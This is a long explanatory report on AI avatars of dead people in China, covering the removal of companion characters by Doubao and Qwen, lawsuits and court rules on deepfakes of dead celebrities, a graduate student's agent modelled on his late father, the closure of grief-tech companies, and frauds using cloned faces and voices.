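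### Doubao and Qwen remove their characters

The largest platforms went further than the rules required. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Doubao told users on 3 July that the feature for building their own characters would close on 15 July. Alibaba announced a day later that its chatbot Qwen would switch off human-like and user-made characters on 10 July. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June.

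The rules do not forbid adults from talking to avatars of dead relatives. Doubao's notice gave "product function adjustments" as the reason for the change, and neither ByteDance nor Alibaba answered questions for Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). The most plausible reason, given in Lv's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (2026), is that regulators had not yet published detailed standards and the companies did not know how to comply. Age was probably a particular difficulty, because anyone could create a virtual mother by typing a description, and a platform with hundreds of millions of users had to know which of them were children. Some users suggested checking real names or charging for access instead. Either would have been kinder to mourners, but a company running a general-purpose assistant had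 little to gain from the extra work.

ByteDance directed its users to Maoxiang. The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* says that neither Doubao nor Qwen let people take a character with them. On 20 July, however, Doubao's customer service told Yangtse Evening Post that users could now move a character's settings with one click, but only to Maoxiang. Doubao kept old conversations readable until 15 October, while Qwen users lost theirs at the shutdown.

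Luo Mengmeng did not talk to her AI grandfather on the last day it was available. After midnight she typed "Grandpa" and got a red exclamation mark and a message saying the character was now private and could not receive messages. Ms Yang said the shutdown felt as if her relative were leaving her a second time. Ma Lingyan, who teaches journalism and communication at Minzu University of China, told Yangtse Evening Post that a sudden shutdown can disturb people much as the end of a human relationship does. People who mourn a character also get little sympathy, because others see only a program. Ma did not think platforms had to run a character forever, and she credited most of them with giving notice, but she suggested longer transitions and referrals to psychological help for users at high risk. Article 20 of the rules requires only advance notice, or a prompt announcement if advance notice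 is impossible.

The shutdowns were also a missed chance to learn whether mourners become dependent on the avatars. Researchers would struggle to get permission to take avatars away from many bereaved people on a fixed date. Three companies did so within about two weeks, but nobody seems to have measured the users' grief before and afterwards. Ms Yang said she would have to walk the road ahead alone, and planned to steady herself before thinking about what came next.

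Neither Super Brain nor Silicon Intelligence, which specialise in avatars of the dead, appears to have announced any changes because of the rules. Super Brain already vetted its clients, so it may have needed to add little more than reminders, an emergency contact and a way to detect over-reliance. It may also have gained customers among mourners who had used Doubao as a free alternative. According to Sixth Tone, smaller companion apps stayed open, and several reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began asking for identity documents.

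The rules largely do not cover the cheapest part of the trade. Luo Mengmeng could not get Doubao's voice settings to sound like her grandfather, so she sent his old voice messages to a seller on the shopping site Taobao, who cloned his voice. A seller who supplies only a voice, without conversation, does not provide emotional interaction and so has none of these duties.

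## Dead celebrities and the Supreme People's Court's rule

Luo Mengmeng paid a stranger to clone her grandfather's voice because she wanted to hear it again. But in early 2024, strangers were also copying dead entertainers whose families had not asked for this. Asia News Network's *AI 'resurrection' of dead stars raises ethical, legal concerns* (2024), an article from China Daily, describes two such clips. In one, the likeness of Qiao Renliang, a mainland singer and actor who took his own life in 2016, introduces himself and adds, "I haven't really left." In the other, the likeness of Coco Lee, a Hong Kong-born singer who died in July 2023, wishes viewers well.

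*Chinese Boom in AI-Generated Clips of Dead, Living Stars May Be Illegal* (Chen and Zheng, 2024) reports that the makers posted clips on short-video platforms, many took orders for more, and some recruited apprentices. A clip of 30 to 60 seconds cost 80 to 600 yuan. Other subjects included the basketball player Kobe Bryant, the singer Yao Beina and the actor Godfrey Gao. Because these clips are fixed videos, the companion rules would probably not cover them even now.

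On 16 March 2024 Qiao's father, Qiao Kangqiang, demanded the removal of all AI videos of his son. Nobody had asked the family for permission, and he said the videos were like "rubbing salt on our wounds". Lu writes in *Father of dead China singer blasts blogger’s digital version of late son* that untrue press reports and online abuse may have worsened the depression that preceded his son's death. The parents themselves use their son's name on a Douyin account where they promote the skincare brand he founded.

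Coco Lee's family issued a lawyer's statement in late March that gave platforms and video makers seven days to remove the material. The statement described the strain on her mother in particular. Godfrey Gao's family made a similar demand, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized AI 'Resurrection' of Deceased Celebrities Sparks Legal and Ethical Backlash* (2024).

The platforms' response is less clear. China Daily's mid-April article, published after the seven days had passed, mentions no removals. It counted more than 50 Weibo topics about AI-cloned celebrities, many with millions of views, though a topic can stay up after the video it discusses is gone. Some commenters there defended the clips as memorials.

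The musician Bao Xiaobai taught himself to use AI and made a similar avatar of his daughter Bao Rong, who had died in 2021 at the age of 22. Huang Jinquan cites this as a case in which an avatar comforted the family. Nothing suggests that either Bao Rong or Qiao Renliang had agreed to become an avatar. The difference is that Bao Rong's father wanted the avatar, whereas strangers forced Qiao's on his father. If the law allows one and not the other for that reason, it protects the fathers rather than their dead children.

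### What Article 994 protects

Chinese courts protected dead entertainers long before AI avatars. In 1987 a Tianjin newspaper serialised a novel about a singer with the stage name Hehuanü, who had died in 1944. Her mother sued, and in 1989 the Supreme People's Court advised that the law protected the singer's reputation after her death and that her mother could bring the case.

Article 994 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2021, made this a general rule. It protects a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and remains, and the list ends with a word meaning "and so on". The Fujian newspaper 海峡都市报 quotes the order of claimants in *“复活”已逝明星涉及哪些法律问题？* (2024). The spouse, children and parents come first, with equal standing. Siblings, grandparents and grandchildren can sue only if the dead person has no spouse or children and both parents are dead. Coco Lee's mother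 could therefore sue, but Lee's sisters could not while their mother was alive.

Article 994 does not mention the voice, which may matter more than the face for a singer. The Civil Code protects a living person's voice by applying the rules on likeness, and a judge could use the article's "and so on" to do the same for the dead, but does not have to. The article also does not specify whether an avatar needs anyone's consent. It gives no claim to friends, fans or unmarried partners, so Ms Liu, who recreated her dead boyfriend in Doubao, could not sue under it if a stranger put his face in an advertisement.

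Lawyers already disagreed in 2024 about how broadly the article applied. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, called any AI resurrection without the near relatives' consent a very typical infringement. Zheng Ning of the Communication University of China agreed that even a memorial needs the family's permission, and added that an avatar that distorts the person may be unlawful even with permission.

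Sun Mingxi, a senior judge at the Beijing Internet Court, was more lenient. She told China Daily that people may use published portraits of the dead for non-profit purposes such as commemorating an ancestor. But she thought commercial use, or use to attract views, risked several kinds of infringement, and that even a non-profit video could cause legal trouble if shared widely. On her approach, a fan could probably make a clip of Coco Lee and keep it private, but a blogger who posted one to gain followers would risk infringement.

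### What the court added in 2026

Under Article 4 of the Supreme People's Court's Opinions, courts should regulate "AI resurrection of the dead". Anyone who uses generative AI on a dead person's name or likeness must respect the law and "public order and good morals", a standard that lets Chinese judges condemn conduct that no specific rule forbids. The article also treats the living and the dead differently.

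| | Living person | Dead person |
|---|---|---|
| Whose consent matters | The person's own | Not specified |
| What the maker must have done | Made a recognisable avatar and used or published it | Made or used an avatar without authorisation |
| What must follow | Nothing further | Infringement of the dead person's name, likeness, reputation or similar interests |
| Cloned voice | Expressly protected | Not mentioned |
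| Who can sue | The person | Near relatives, under Article 994 |

Some of the official press overstated the change. *AI换脸拟声、AI复活逝者，最高法划红线了！* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's People's Daily, credits the Opinions with extending protection to the dead, which Article 994 had done more than five years earlier. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), in the court system's newspaper, lists AI resurrection among "unlawful acts". Taken literally, that would include Zhang Xinyu's avatar of her father, but Article 4 covers only avatars that are made or used without authorisation and that infringe the dead person's interests.

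Under the Opinions, a maker can no longer plausibly argue that Article 994 is irrelevant to avatars because it predates the technology. The Opinions also suggest that making an avatar can be enough for liability, even if nobody publishes it. A judge would still have to base the judgment on Article 994, because the Opinions are guidance.

### Whether the family must prove harm

Suppose a fan posts a respectful clip of a dead singer, earns nothing from it and invents no scandal, and the singer's mother sues. Article 4 requires that the unauthorised avatar "cause" an infringement, so the fan could argue that the mother must show something beyond the clip itself, such as mockery, sexual content or a false endorsement. The sentence about living people contains no such requirement, which supports the fan's argument.

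The mother can answer that an unauthorised copy of her daughter's face is enough to infringe her daughter's likeness. Under the Civil Code, living people do not have to prove insult or profit when their likeness is copied without permission. Article 4 also lists likeness separately from reputation, and listing it separately would add little if relatives always had to show damage to reputation.

Her reading seems better for anything public. Nothing in the Qiao clip insulted him, so under the fan's reading the rule would not cover the sort of video that families had complained about. The fan's reading suits avatars that stay private, where Judge Sun's tolerance for commemoration also makes the most sense.

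The maker must also be at fault. Under Article 3, judges must consider, among other things, how far a user could foresee and control the damage. A blogger who orders a video of a dead star knows whose face it is, so fault should be easy to show.

The company behind the software, by contrast, becomes liable under Article 7 for what its system generates if the rights holder notifies it and it does not act promptly. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the sender's real identity. The article sets no fixed deadline, but the seven days that Coco Lee's family allowed may now be generous. In a copyright case that the court publicised in September, an AI search company escaped liability after removing links to pirated television series on the day it received the complaint.

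### Whose permission counts

The Chinese word for "without authorisation" in Article 4, 擅自 (*shànzì*), describes someone who acts on their own authority. The article does not specify who can authorise an avatar, but the near relatives are the obvious candidates because, unlike an employer, they can sue. SenseTime, an AI company, had a likeness of its dead founder, Tang Xiao'ou, address a company meeting. Doing that without his family's agreement would be unwise under Article 4.

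Relatives may disagree with one another. In 2025 a tea company made an AI video of the dead tea expert Zhang Tianfu endorsing its products, and his family threatened to sue. OECD's *AI-Generated Video of Deceased Tea Expert Sparks Legal and Ethical Controversy* (2025), a machine-written summary, describes the video as lacking "full consent from the family". That may mean one relative had agreed, but the wording is weak evidence.

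If a widow signs such a contract and her son objects, the company would argue that it did not act on its own authority. The son would argue that Article 994 gives him his own claim, which his mother cannot sign away. He has the better case, because the article ranks them equally and gives neither the power to waive the other's rights. A careful advertiser would get signatures from the spouse, every child and both parents. An estranged son could then block the project or demand money, which is tolerable for an advertisement but would be harsher for a memorial that everyone else in the family wanted.

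Article 4 has no exemption for relatives who make the avatar themselves. If a father published an avatar of his dead child against the mother's wishes, she would have the same standing to sue him as to sue a stranger. He would presumably argue that a parent needs nobody's authorisation, and the Opinions don't settle whether he is right. An avatar he kept private would be much less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

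### When nobody will sue

Huang Jinquan hopes that AI will let Confucius explain his teaching and show Genghis Khan riding to war again. Neither man has a living near relative, because the category extends only as far as grandchildren. A recent star who was unmarried, childless and an only child also has none once their parents and grandparents are dead. Article 4 still forbids violations of public order and good morals, but a court cannot apply that standard until somebody brings a case.

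The Civil Code protects the names and likenesses of heroes and martyrs separately, and prosecutors can sue over them if no relative does. Few entertainers would qualify for this protection. Regulators are more likely to protect them, because makers of unlawful AI content can also face administrative penalties, as Zheng Ning noted.

Customers may also have a claim. Liu Yan (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, reports that the Opinions support punitive damages when a seller commits fraud by faking a celebrity's endorsement with AI. Someone who bought tea because a dead expert seemed to recommend it could sue without help from the expert's family. But the customer must have been deceived, so the rule would do little against a clearly labelled avatar.

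Cases where the family makes money from the avatar are harder. Huang Jinquan cites a revenue study reporting that Michael Jackson owed $500 million when he died in 2009 and that his estate was worth more than $1.5 billion by 2014. Families often have good reasons to make money from a dead relative's name, and Qiao's parents are keeping his business running. *Rethinking the rights of the deceased* (Anzalone, 2024) opens with an AI version of the actor Jimmy Stewart reading a bedtime story, a use his family had approved. But if all the relatives entitled to sue have sold their permission, no one is left to object on the dead person's behalf.

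Judge Sun said that anyone using a dead person's portrait must fully respect the wishes that person had expressed, but Article 4 does not mention those wishes. The American actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left the rights to his likeness to a foundation and restricted their use for 25 years. Chinese law could let people name someone outside the family to enforce such a choice, which would also help those with no family.

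### Injunctions and decided cases

A video can reach millions of people in a day, long before the end of a lawsuit that can take a year or more. Article 997 of the Civil Code therefore lets courts order a person to stop violating someone's personality rights before any judgment, if waiting would cause damage that is hard to repair. In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court announced that it would step up the use of these orders, according to MLex's *China's top court to step up injunction enforcement to protect personality rights* (2025).

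Article 8 of the Opinions applies the procedure to AI. Si Yanli, an official in the court's research office, gave the example of a person whose face appears in fabricated sexual content. A court can order the users to stop and order platforms and AI companies to take measures, so the victim does not have to track down every anonymous maker. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, stresses in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026) that an order must not go further than necessary.

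The Supreme People's Court published a model case on 16 September. Two video bloggers with more than 20 million followers between them had been insulting a third, Ms Li, since July 2023, and had urged their fans to attack her. Li sued that October, but the attacks continued, and in March 2024 she applied for an injunction. A court in Changchun ordered the pair to stop for six months or face fines or detention. It considered how fast and how widely the material was spreading and whether compensation afterwards could make up for the damage.

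Qiao's father could meet much of that test. A Weibo topic about his complaint had drawn more than 240 million views by the end of March 2024, and money would hardly make up for the harm the videos did to him. But Article 997 protects the applicant's own personality rights, and the videos showed his son's face. A judge could read the article together with Article 994 and let him apply. If the judge refused, he could sue and ask for an ordinary interim order under the Civil Procedure Law.

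As of early December 2026, no Chinese court appears to have published a judgment on an avatar of a dead person. The decided cases concern living people. In April 2024, in the country's first case on an AI-generated voice, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copying a recognisable voice without consent can be unlawful, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026).

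A later case from the same court, also among the September model cases, is closer to the tea advertisement. A company selling parenting books hired a livestreamer, who combined clips of a well-known speaker's lectures with an AI imitation of the speaker's voice. In July 2025 the court ordered the company to apologise and pay 120,000 yuan of the 250,000 claimed. The company had not made the videos, but it had failed to check whether the speaker had agreed. A tea seller who hired someone to recreate a dead expert with AI could expect a similar argument from the expert's family, at least about the use of his face.

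### Who is wronged

Article 994 lets living relatives sue over an injury to a dead person. Judge Sun explains that they can sue because they may feel harmed themselves. Their distress is real, but it doesn't explain every case in which a dead person seems to have been wronged. Suppose an actress writes that she never wants anyone to recreate her, and after her death her family licenses an avatar of her to sell shampoo. Most people would think she had been treated badly, even if none of her relatives were upset.

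Epicurus would have disagreed, because he argued that death is nothing to us, since when it comes we no longer exist. By that reasoning, a clip posted in 2024 cannot shame or frighten a man who died in 2016. Thomas Nagel replied in "Death" (1970) that a harm need not be felt. For example, a man whose friends ridicule him behind his back is worse off even if he never finds out. But that man is alive, and it is harder to say who is harmed when the person is dead.

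George Pitcher, in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984), and Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), thought the victim was the person as they were before death. People care about some things that will happen after they die, such as how others remember them, and later events can defeat those interests. On this view, the shampoo advertisement makes it true that the actress had cared about something that would not happen, without changing her past. James Stacey Taylor defends Epicurus against this argument in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012) and denies that anything that happens after people die can harm them.

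People also want things that have little to do with themselves, which is a difficulty for Pitcher and Feinberg. A football fan's life does not seem to go worse because his team is relegated ten years after his funeral. Pitcher and Feinberg can limit their claim to interests closely tied to the person, and few things are more closely tied to a person than their face and the words they appear to say.

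Huang Jinquan agrees with those who think the dead can be wronged, and quotes the legal scholar Edina Harbinja's view that people have a right to control their reputation, dignity and secrets after death. His best argument is that the dead cannot reply. Qiao cannot go on television, as a living singer could, to deny having said something. Huang also objects that avatars give a distorted picture of the person because they rely on fragments such as social media posts. Biographies can do the same, but their readers can see that a biographer is speaking, whereas an avatar seems to be the person.

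His objection to commerce comes from Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, who compare the data a person leaves behind to a corpse and argue that companies must not use it merely as a means to profit. This still permits some commerce. Undertakers make money from the dead, but few people mind, because undertakers carry out what the dead person or the family wanted. The 600-yuan clips were objectionable because they served only the makers and their customers. Huang's hopes for Confucius are hard to reconcile with his own principle, since Confucius never agreed to teach through a language model and has no family to ask.

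Wang Zhenhui objects on Confucian grounds to treating an avatar as a replacement for the dead. The objection rests on the reverence that the living owe the dead, so it does not depend on showing harm. Wang does not reject new technology on this ground, since mourners once replaced the living person who stood in for the dead with a memorial tablet, and later replaced the tablet with a portrait.

In "Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect" (1981), Ernest Partridge agrees with Epicurus that the dead cannot be harmed, but argues that the living benefit from a practice of honouring the wishes of the dead, because everyone will one day depend on it. An actor who dreads being used to advertise tea after his death has something to lose today if the law will ignore his instructions. This seems the strongest reason to put a person's recorded wishes above the family's, and a judge can accept it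 without deciding whether the dead can be harmed.

It offers less help with people who left no instructions, some of whom died too early to imagine the technology. An avatar of Teresa Teng, who died in 1995, sang with the singer Zhou Shen at Jiangsu Television's New Year's Eve concert in 2021. In such cases, a public avatar should probably need the family's permission. If the family refuses, fans miss a video, but allowing the avatar can spread invented words under a real person's face. The public also has an interest, since viewers may take those words for the truth.

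## A father rebuilt at home in three hours

Xue Hanlin's father, a schoolteacher in Raohe, a county on China's border with Russia, died of a heart attack in May 2021, aged 43. Xue, who was 21, could not cry at the funeral, and for years he never opened their old WeChat messages. In March 2026, by then a graduate student in AI at Peking University, he rebuilt his father as an AI agent in a little over three hours. He did it himself rather than hiring a company such as Super Brain. Most of the rules on avatars of the dead impose duties on companies, so it is unclear how many apply to him.

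### How the agent turned out

Xue got the idea from *Her*, a 2013 film about a man's relationship with an AI operating system, which he rewatched on 16 March. Huang Xinyue, who interviewed him, writes that he already had an agent for emotional companionship, built for his research. Between about two and five in the morning, he loaded the WeChat messages into it and connected voice cloning and a real-time digital human. The agent keeps updating itself after the import.

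The three hours therefore don't include the earlier work or his training. Sixth Tone's *Looking for Closure, a Grandson Built a Ghost in the Machine* describes Yu Jialin, a 29-year-old software engineer who spent weeks of long nights building a copy of his grandfather. A woman whom Huang Xinyue calls Yiyi had an AI version of her dead mother within minutes, after uploading their WeChat history and a dozen or so photographs to a ready-made app. She needed no technical skill, but she depended on the app's owner, who charges five yuan a month to keep the conversations. Building an agent without such a service still seems to require skills like Xue's or Yu's.

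Shortly after five, Xue asked his father what he was doing. The agent answered that he was lying down reading a novel, and added a grinning emoji. Xue then explained that his father had died in 2021 and now existed as an AI, and that he himself was about to start a doctorate. In short lines, the agent replied that it didn't know what to say and that Xue had gone much further than expected, then asked how his mother was. When Xue wrote that he missed his father, it told him in north-eastern dialect to stop making a scene. Xue says he cried more than he had when his father died.

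The agent seems to have picked up the father's way of deflecting emotion with a joke. When Xue offered to take him fishing by motorcycle, it refused to ride with him in case he crashed. But it was probably more generous with praise than the real man. "Well done, you've got a future" was almost the only praise the father ever gave Xue, and the only approval the AI found in the messages. On the first morning, the agent told Xue it had known he could do it. This may reflect the encouraging manner of most chatbots more than his father.

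At six o'clock Xue sent screenshots to his mother, who replied with a crying emoji and asked when she could talk to him too. She had burned nearly all her husband's belongings but kept his phone. Xue wanted more data, so she gave it to him. He had known little about the life recorded on it. His father had played online pool with friends and learned to make knives. Two months before his death, he had asked a freight depot the price of shipping an old Suzuki AX100 motorcycle. Xue had been looking for the same model since 2022 to remember him by.

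Xue used the phone to make a second version, which mentioned his father's friends and was closer to the man's real personality, but he didn't like it. "This is not the father I know," he told Huang Xinyue, explaining that he wanted only the side of his father that belonged to the family. He then stopped talking to the agent and hadn't resumed when Huang's article appeared more than three months later. He keeps it in a metal box about the size of a stack of CDs and plans to go back to it if something comes up.

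The bereaved people in the Colorado experiment only forgave errors, but Xue rejected a more accurate version. A customer's approval is therefore an even poorer guide to whether an avatar resembles the dead person, since a company that asked Xue to choose would have delivered the less accurate first version.

### What viewers and the press objected

Xue posted a video about the agent. Some viewers were moved, some were doubtful, and some offered him tens of thousands of yuan to recreate their own relatives. Viewers were similarly divided in 2023, when a young Shanghai designer known as Wu Wuliu posted a conversation with an AI version of his grandmother on the video site Bilibili. Some viewers called it disrespectful to the dead, according to i21st.cn's *00后小伙用AI技术“复活”奶奶* (2023).

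In *AI“复活”逝者要有清晰边界*, a commentary from the website of China's official trade-union federation, Chen Wenjie (2026) objects less to what Xue did than to what might follow. Chen regards using an avatar within the family, and only as far as necessary, as largely a personal choice about how to mourn. Circulating it publicly or profiting from it, in Chen's view, also raises concerns about the dignity of the dead, the feelings of other relatives and the public interest. Chen fears that sellers will use continuous conversation and pay-to-unlock features to deepen dependence, and praises Xue's restraint in not talking to his father again.

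The praise is a little misplaced, because Xue stopped after the second version disappointed him. His case doesn't show that a mourner who gets exactly the father he wants will put him away in a box. It is still somewhat reassuring, because he also had the first version and apparently didn't go back to it. He could have done so any evening at no cost, with no company trying to keep him talking.

### When each rule begins to apply

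Chen distinguishes family use from public use much as Chinese law does, but some of the rules begin to apply earlier than others.

| Rule | Agent kept private | Conversations posted | Agent released for others to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code | Yes, though a lawsuit is unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Personal Information Protection Law | No | Probably | Yes |
| 2025 labelling rules | No | Yes | Yes |
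| Companion rules | No | No | Yes, if it offers continuing emotional interaction |
| April draft, not in force | Probably not | Perhaps, if the post shows a simulated person | Yes, if the agent has a human appearance |

Article 72 of the Personal Information Protection Law exempts individuals who handle personal information for personal or family affairs. A son who loads his father's messages into a computer and shows the replies to his mother clearly fits that description. His position would be weaker if he also used the messages in experiments for his doctorate, as someone who adapted a research agent might. The exemption covers only him, so if the agent sends each question to a company's language model, the company must still follow the law when it handles what it receives.

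The companion rules do not apply to Xue because he offers no service to the public, so his agent does not have to remind him of the time after two hours or contact someone if he threatens suicide. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) reports that when chatbot companies removed user-made personas in July, some users exported chat histories of a million characters or more and loaded them into programs on their own machines. Those users had lost AI lovers, but the widower in Yangtse Evening Post who had recreated his wife also asked how to export their conversations, and whether he would have to copy them sentence by sentence. The companies removed the personas in response to rules meant to protect dependent users, and this has pushed some of those users towards software with no provider to protect them.

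The Civil Code has no general exemption for family affairs, so a close relative could in principle object even to an agent used only at home, though they would have to find out about it before suing. When Xue's mother rang him in 2021, he asked whether it was his grandfather or his father, so his father's father was presumably alive then. If he still is, the grandfather has the same standing as Xue and Xue's mother. Yu Jialin is in a weaker position because he had not told his parents about the copy of his grandfather, and one of them, as the dead man's child, ranks ahead of him.

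**Posting the conversations.** Article 72's exemption for family affairs doesn't limit how many people can see the material. The European Union has a similar exemption for "purely" personal or household activity, but in 2003 the EU's highest court ruled in the Lindqvist case that it does not cover publishing on the open internet. Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer, had put details about her colleagues on a website, including one woman's foot injury. Chinese judges don't have to follow that ruling, but they would probably find it hard to treat a video open to millions of strangers as a family matter. A post that only a few relatives can see is a much easier case.

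The 2025 labelling rules cover text as well as pictures and sound, so Xue would have had to declare a screenshot of his father's replies as AI-generated, even if the story made the use of AI obvious.

The April draft would add less, since it doesn't seem to cover text alone. It would cover a clip of the father's moving face if Xue counted as a user. But the draft defines users as people who use a service somebody provides, and Xue could argue that he used his own software. That argument would be weaker if a company supplied the animated face.

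If Xue put the agent of his father online for strangers to talk to, he would be offering the public continuing emotional interaction, and the companion rules would apply even if he charged nothing. One graduate student could hardly manage the crisis monitoring, age checks and security assessment that those rules require.

Taking money from the viewers who offered it would be a less obvious case. Advertising for orders on social media is surely a service to the public, though building one agent for a friend arguably is not. Article 72 would help him little even with a single paid commission, because he would be handling another family's affairs.

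Xue could also publish only the code, without his father's messages. Anyone who downloads it and runs it at home is in the same position as Xue, so a thousand families could use the program without there being a provider under the companion rules. If one of them started a business with it, Xue might become a technical supporter under the April draft. The 2023 regulations on deep synthesis already require suppliers of face- and voice-editing tools to prompt users to get the separate consent of the person concerned, which a dead person cannot give. An online tutorial is even less like a service than published code is. Ms Liu, who recreated her boyfriend in Doubao, learned from a post on the social network Xiaohongshu how to clone a dead person's voice.

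Developers have already released copies of particular people as "skills", packages of files that give a general-purpose AI agent a new role. Shortly before Xue posted his video, a skill that imitates a user's former partner had become popular among programmers. In April 2026, OECD's *Unauthorized AI Clone of Zhang Xuefeng Sparks Legal and Ethical Controversy* (2026) reported that developers had released a skill that imitated a dead educator, using his copyrighted works and personal data without consent, and that his company was investigating. The company may be able to sue over any copyrights it owns, but the claim over his name and reputation belongs to his near relatives. Even if they win, they can't recall every copy that people have downloaded.

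### Other people in the father's messages

On the first morning, Xue's agent said that a Dr Guo had always told the father he worried too much about his heart, and that the worry had proved justified. The father had known about his heart condition for years, so the doctor may well be real. The remark, since published in Huang Xinyue's article, makes a living doctor look careless, and readers cannot know whether the father wrote anything like it or the model made it up. If it is false and people can identify the doctor, it could damage a reputation that the Civil Code protects. Whoever chose to publish it could not easily defend it as the agent's opinion.

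In his video, Wu Wuliu asked the AI grandmother what she used to say to his father on the phone. She answered that she told him not to drink or play cards, and to save money. Viewers therefore learned about his father's habits. The father may not have minded, but he should have been the one to decide whether to share them.

The father's phone raises the problem on a larger scale. Xue was a party to the conversations he loaded first, but not to his father's chats with friends. A friend who confided in his father about a divorce ten years ago could not have expected a program to process the message and perhaps repeat it to Xue. Article 1033 of the Civil Code forbids individuals as well as companies to handle other people's private information without their explicit consent, unless another law allows it. Read strictly, it could apply before anyone posts anything. Legal experts quoted by Wenhui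 Daily (2024) warned that the data needs careful handling even when the family asks for the avatar.

Asking every contact in a phone for permission would be impractical, but a builder can do much to protect their privacy without it, for example by loading only the dead person's half of each chat, replacing names and leaving out group conversations. A reply such as "I'm sorry she left you" would still reveal a friend's divorce, and replies without the messages they answer make a worse avatar. These precautions are probably enough for an agent that stays at home and talks to one person. Before releasing it, the builder should remove the friends' conversations altogether, because a stranger can keep asking questions until the agent reveals something private.

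The father may have had secrets he wanted to keep. Only his near relatives could sue over a breach of his privacy, and they are the people reading his phone. Xue found material about pool, knives and a motorcycle. Another son might find evidence of a debt or an affair, and the agent might mention it the first time his mother asked to talk.

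## What happens to the data

Xue Hanlin keeps his father's agent in a metal box. Customers of an avatar company have less control, because the company holds copies of the dead person's face, voice and messages and runs the software that uses them to generate conversation. The family may lose the avatar if the company closes, and strangers may get the material if the company is careless or dishonest.

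### HereAfter and StoryFile

In 2016 James Vlahos recorded the life story of his father, who had terminal lung cancer, and turned the 203-page transcript into a chatbot. A few weeks after his father died in 2017, Vlahos's seven-year-old son asked to talk to Grandpa's chatbot again, according to a September 2026 commentary by the Chinese technology outlet Zimubang. HereAfter, which Vlahos helped found two years later, grew out of those recordings.

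HereAfter AI launched its platform in November 2021 and promised that customers could share their voices and stories "for generations to come" (HereAfter AI, 2021). The platform lasted less than five years. Customers could pay $3.99 to $7.99 a month or $199.99 once. HereAfter said on its website that customers who paid once would never have to pay again, and that every customer could download their recordings if the company had to shut down.

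The funeral-trade site Obitley reported HereAfter's closure on 18 July 2026. In a notice on its home page, *It's time for us to say goodbye*, the company told account holders to send an email if they wanted their recordings. The notice includes no deadline or explanation of what will happen to recordings that nobody requests. Some relatives may also have trouble requesting files, because the person who recorded the memories needed a paid account, while relatives listened through free ones. A daughter, for example, may have to request files from her dead father's account.

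Even customers who get their files back can no longer hold a conversation, because a folder of audio files can't answer questions. Zimubang thinks this matters more than the trouble of retrieving the files, which may be true for someone who used the app every week. Losing the recordings would be worse, though, because they are the father's own words and may exist nowhere else. Super Brain's customers, by contrast, probably still have the photographs and messages they handed over, but the company has the voice model and the written description of the person's character.

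StoryFile's customers came close to a similar loss. The company, which filmed people answering questions, filed for bankruptcy protection in New York in May 2024. Westfair Online reported that it declared $1.5 million in assets and $10.5 million in liabilities, including $150,000 in refunds. Zimubang gives lower figures for both assets and liabilities. *Mourners can now speak to AI versions of dead friends and relatives* (Grieshaber and Hadero, 2024) reported that StoryFile was setting up a "fail-safe" system to give families access to all their material if the company went out of business.

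StoryFile survived, but in early 2025 its assets went to Key 7, an Alabama investment company to which it already owed at least $1.25 million. When StoryFile (2025) announced the sale, it promised new products but did not mention the families' recordings or the fail-safe. The families may well have kept their access, but they ended up depending on a creditor of the company they had entrusted with their recordings.

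Zimubang took these cases as a warning that mourners must now worry about whether the company will stay in business long enough, as well as about renewing their subscriptions. It also doubts that grief alone can support such a business. It cites Anthony, a 55-year-old laboratory technician who paid $30 to create a character based on a dead relative on the companion platform Botify. He was thinking of cancelling because he needed it less. A company may therefore lose customers because it has comforted them well. Eternos, which built voice copies of people for their families, has renamed itself Uare.ai and now mainly targets living professionals who want to sell their expertise.

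Huxiu, a Chinese business site that republished the commentary, warned in its summary that users could lose their AI relative as well as the real one. Melissa Lunardini, the chief clinical officer of the grief-support platform Help Texts, made a similar point to Rolling Stone's Canadian edition. The warning applies to China even though both companies are American, and users there could lose an AI relative without the provider going bankrupt. Doubao and Qwen weren't short of money when they removed their users' characters in July.

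### Fraud with cloned faces and voices

Chinese police have recorded many frauds that used cloned faces, but the reported cases involve imitations of living people. According to a September 2026 notice from the Ministry of Public Security, cited in AIX财经's *我被AI诈骗盯上了* (2026), police had solved more than 300 face-swapping frauds involving over 500 million yuan, an average of more than 1.6 million yuan a case. Police solved 258,000 telephone and online frauds of all kinds in 2025 alone, so face-swapping seems to be a small part of the problem, although some victims may never learn that the face they saw was faked.

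The same article describes a swindler who courted a woman online with photographs of a lawyer living in Australia. When she asked for a video call, he took nearly an hour to prepare and then appeared with the lawyer's face. She thought the voice didn't match the face. She searched for the photographs, found the lawyer's real account, and didn't hand over the $50,000 that the swindler wanted her to invest. Other swindlers imitate relatives. *“孙子”成了数字人，视频里哭碎心* (2026), in the state magazine Banyuetan, describes a fake grandson who weeps on a video call and says he urgently needs money to pay for damage he has caused. Some swindlers pose as couriers to record people's voices, according to Litchi News.

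A dead person's face is less useful for this kind of fraud, because most people who would send him money know he has died. The fraud could still work on a distant friend or on someone whose family has hidden the death from them, like the mother in Shandong. Living relatives are probably in greater danger, because the material for an avatar can include their faces in family videos, their voices and the pet names they use. A swindler would need these to imitate a surviving son.

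In 2026, after the singer Liu Huan died, sellers used an AI-generated woman claiming to be his wife, Lu Lu, to sell a herbal powder with stories of his last days. The Beijing News's *AI批量造“明星家属”* (2026) describes a 21-minute video in which she spent 11 minutes on the couple's health, which she said they had ruined by overworking when they were young. The makers of one such video added real footage of Liu and labelled the video as AI-generated. It still drew tens of thousands of likes and shares, and some viewers placed orders, according to *有人用AI伪造刘欢家属卖货* (2026). This is evidence against relying on labels, at least when real and generated scenes appear together.

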